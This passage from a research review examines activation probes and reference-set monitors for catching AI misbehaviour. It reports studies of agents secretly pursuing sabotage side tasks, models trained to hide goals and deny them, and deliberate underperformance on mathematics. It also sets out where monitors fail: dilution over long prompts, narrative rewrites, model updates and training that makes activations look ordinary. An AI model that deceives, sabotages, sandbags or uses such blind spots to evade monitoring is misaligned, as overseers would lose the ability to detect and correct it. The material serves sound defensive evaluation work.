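Averaging across tokens diluted the harmful requests, and the attention probe's learned token weights did little to prevent this. The averaging linear probe missed 99% of the attacks. It also flagged only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so an operator watching the number of alarms would not have noticed the failure.

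Taking the highest running average finds the request but causes more false alarms on long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe instead computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. A probe trained on long prompts did only slightly better and cost 22 times as much to train.

The windowed probe fixed the problem with length but not the other shifts. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as narratives. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the first group and 21% of the second. Using the probe but sending its least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error rate than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

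*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well probes trained on synthetic data work on data from other sources. The probes were trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognize requests where a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training prompts, and the six test datasets included medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false alarm rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. These figures may be somewhat generous, because GPT-4o also labeled the test cases and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones.

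Training further on just 32 labeled examples from the same source as the test data, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe. With more examples, it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's errors on handwritten prompts suggest that it still relied partly on individual words. For example, it rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

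The largest change between training and testing is in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). FIBS, short for Falsehoods in Broad Settings, is a collection of 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether the model makes a statement that it believes to be false. Most are fairly simple conversations written by models other than the monitored one. The researchers trained probes on these transcripts and used the probes to monitor AI agents that had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task during ordinary work. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

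The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the sabotage benchmark SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on another, BashArena. The strongest text monitors, which saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap in recall was much larger. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another open model. Steps before the sabotage counted as harmless, which made it harder for a probe to do well just by detecting the secret instructions.

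However, the researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test, so the recall figures don't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would have worked as well. On BashArena, vaguer questions caused false alarms in long episodes, so they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", but an operator may not know which question to ask.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the models didn't have. AUROC was 0.90–1.00 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. For that model, AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behavior.

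One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. When the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. When it described the user as a free-tier user, the probe caught 2%. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in its free-tier role. A monitor's test results in one role may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance in another. A simpler score, based on how likely the model was to admit to lying when asked, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

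### What the probe results imply for a reference set

The probe studies show that activations can carry useful information about misbehavior in settings very different from the training data, so the information may still be there when a distance score fails under shift. But the probes learned which differences to ignore from labeled examples, which a distance score doesn't use. High recall from a FIBS probe therefore doesn't suggest that a monitor with only benign examples would catch the same sabotage or avoid flagging unfamiliar harmless work.

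Distance-based monitors should share some of the probes' problems. Averaging activations over a whole conversation before computing a distance would dilute the signal from a short harmful request, much as it did for the averaging probe. The monitor could also wrongly flag harmless long inputs, since Ronchetti found that long inputs lie farther from short stored examples. A builder therefore needs to test on both harmful and harmless long inputs. A few examples from deployment would probably help here too, and a reference set needs only benign ones.

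### Detecting shift without labels

An operator can look for shift by checking whether the distribution of the monitor's scores has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four classifiers that read text. The method uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. The statistic is the largest difference, across all cutoffs, between the share of old scores and the share of new scores below the cutoff. If 90% of old scores and 60% of new ones are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.3. An alarm means the traffic as a whole has changed, but it doesn't identify any conversation as bad.

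Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks. A test succeeded if the detector raised an alarm only after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The detector succeeded in 86.8% of 800 tests. It raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so every failure involved a false alarm. With the shorter window, the alarm came after about 40 shifted prompts on average.

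These shifts were obvious because mostly harmful prompts completely replaced harmless ones. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, the KS detector caught the shift in at least 80% of streams only when about 20% of the traffic had changed. It has no realistic chance of detecting misbehavior that occurs in ten of a million conversations. It is better suited to detecting new kinds of benign traffic or a monitor that has stopped working properly.

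Even for that purpose, it needs representative calibration data. When Leong tested one classifier on a mixture of benign prompts that included code and creative writing, the detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. In the simulation, another detector, which accumulates small deviations over time, detected a change in just 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. But its false alarm rate on mixed benign traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

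After detecting a shift, an operator would like to adapt the calibration set without labeling new cases. Leong tried giving each calibration example x the weight

w(x) = p(x | new traffic) / p(x | old traffic).

If legal questions made up 1% of the old traffic and 10% of the new, each legal question in the calibration set would count ten times. In practice, this ratio has to be estimated. Leong used a logistic classifier trained to tell old examples from new ones by their activations.

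The method failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their activations had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and the logistic classifier separated the few hundred old and new examples perfectly. Every calibration example therefore got the minimum weight, and equal weights provide almost no adaptation. A common check, the effective sample size (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², would not reveal this failure because it reaches its maximum when all the weights are equal (300 for 300 weights).

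For each case, the adapted method outputs a set of plausible labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. On jailbreak prompts, reducing the activations to 32 principal components raised the actual figure for two guard models, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 components, the weights collapsed again on both models. Reweighting also isn't designed to correct for a change in labels, and in this test the calibration examples were all harmless while the shifted ones were all harmful.

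The same failure seems likely with activation monitors, which often use thousands of dimensions and few calibration examples. A builder can check for this by testing the logistic classifier on held-out examples. In a control with no shift, the classifier was 94% accurate on its training examples but had an AUROC of only 0.53 on held-out ones, so the separation was overfitting. If the AUROC on held-out examples is also close to 1, the calibration set probably contains almost nothing like the new traffic. No weighting can fix that, so the operator needs new verified examples.

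### When developers update the model

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models and kept the probes unchanged while updating the models. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantization, 43% after LoRA fine-tuning, and 54% after fine-tuning a quantized model. After either kind of fine-tuning, AUROC ended up below 0.70 in about one in seven cases.

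The loss depended heavily on what the probe was detecting. These figures cover all the updates together:

| What the probe detects | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false alarm rate (percentage points) | Share of cases where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21% |
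| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar | −0.005 | −3.3 | 8% |

For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC barely changed while recall fell by almost 12 points. An operator who checked only AUROC after an update could easily miss the drop in recall.

New probes trained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this regained at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. The map might not be accurate enough for a distance score, because small errors in many directions add up.

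The operator of a reference-set monitor has to recompute the stored activations after a model update, because stale ones can make the monitor miss unfamiliar cases as well as raise false alarms. In the earlier example, the stored vectors were at 0, 10, 20 and 90 degrees, and a new case at 50 degrees was above the alarm threshold because it was 30 degrees from its nearest neighbor. If an update rotates all activations by 30 degrees, the case moves to 80 degrees, only 10 degrees from the old vector at 90, and the monitor raises no alarm. Recomputing the stored vectors restores the 30-degree gap.

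*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) provides the closest evidence on recomputing stored examples. The probe's inputs are the angles between a new activation vector and those of 300 or 600 stored examples, called anchors. In the example above, the inputs would be 50, 40, 30 and 40. When the model changes, the operator runs the anchors through the new model and keeps the same probe.

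The anchor-based probes transferred fairly well even between independently trained models. Probes for unsafe responses had an AUROC of 0.949 on one dataset and 0.875 on another when trained and tested on the same model, and 0.864 and 0.836 when moved to a different model. The anchor-based probes also held up better than ordinary ones when the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models.

But a probe that predicted whether solutions to math problems would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the model's activations did contain the information. Transfer also depended on how well the anchors covered the new examples. When the researchers changed both the model and the dataset, AUROC for unsafe responses fell to 0.65 in the direction where the new examples were farther from the anchors.

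These probes used labels, so the results don't show how well a distance computed without labels would work after an update. They suggest that recomputing stored examples preserves much of the structure a monitor needs, but that the monitor should still be tested again. The threshold also needs recalibrating, because distances in the updated model may have a different scale. The previous version of the model wrote the stored conversations, so the builder should add some verified conversations from the new version.

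### A test protocol

A useful test keeps these sources of error separate. For a reference-set monitor, the builder can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the data by customer, task or attack type, so that closely related cases don't end up in both the development and test sets.
2. Hold out whole kinds of misbehavior from every development decision.
3. Collect benign test cases with new languages, formats, tools, topics and lengths.
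4. Fix the layer, score, reference set and threshold, then run the test once.
5. Report recall for each kind of misbehavior and false alarms for each kind of benign case.
6. Run a text-only monitor on the same cases, with the same false alarm budget.
7. Repeat the test after every model update, first with the old reference activations and threshold, then with recomputed ones.

Related cases can end up in both the training and test sets without anyone noticing. In the refusal benchmark that Gao audited, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data. Removing them lowered the activation probe's recall at the 5% budget by only about one percentage point, but a builder can't know in advance that the effect will be small.

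A kind of misbehavior is held out only if the builder uses it neither to train the monitor nor to choose its settings. If the builder uses examples of data theft to choose the layer or the value of k, data theft is no longer a fair test of new misbehavior. With six known kinds, the builder can develop the monitor on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat until each kind has been held out once. Developers or attackers can also train a model so that its activations look ordinary to a monitor, and shift tests alone do not measure how well the monitor works against such training.

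The benign cases should share the unfamiliar features of the bad ones, such as a letter code. The earlier results with Swahili conversations, unfamiliar names and a reversed balance of yes and no answers show how much such details matter. Small benign sets can also mislead. If a monitor flags none of 20 harmless conversations in a new format, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With no alarms in 100 conversations, the upper limit is 3%.

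The threshold has to stay fixed during the test because the test is partly meant to show whether it still works. In Gao's audit of AI agents, the text-based monitor had the same problem as the activation probe, flagging 20.0% of benign cases with a threshold meant for at most 10%. Averages can also hide where false alarms occur. With a threshold meant for at most 5%, the text-based monitor flagged only two of 75 benign cases, but both were among the 14 set in a simulated Slack workspace.

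The text-only baseline should receive everything the user and the agent's tools have produced by the time the activation monitor gives its score, and nothing later. The builder should also check that the baseline returns a valid score every time. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that commercial language models did worse as monitors than the best open ones because their providers blocked many requests. Leong found that three reasoning models, limited to 16 tokens of output, returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each because they used up the limit before answering. Software that treats a blank answer as "safe" would make such a baseline look far worse than it is, and the activation monitor better by comparison.
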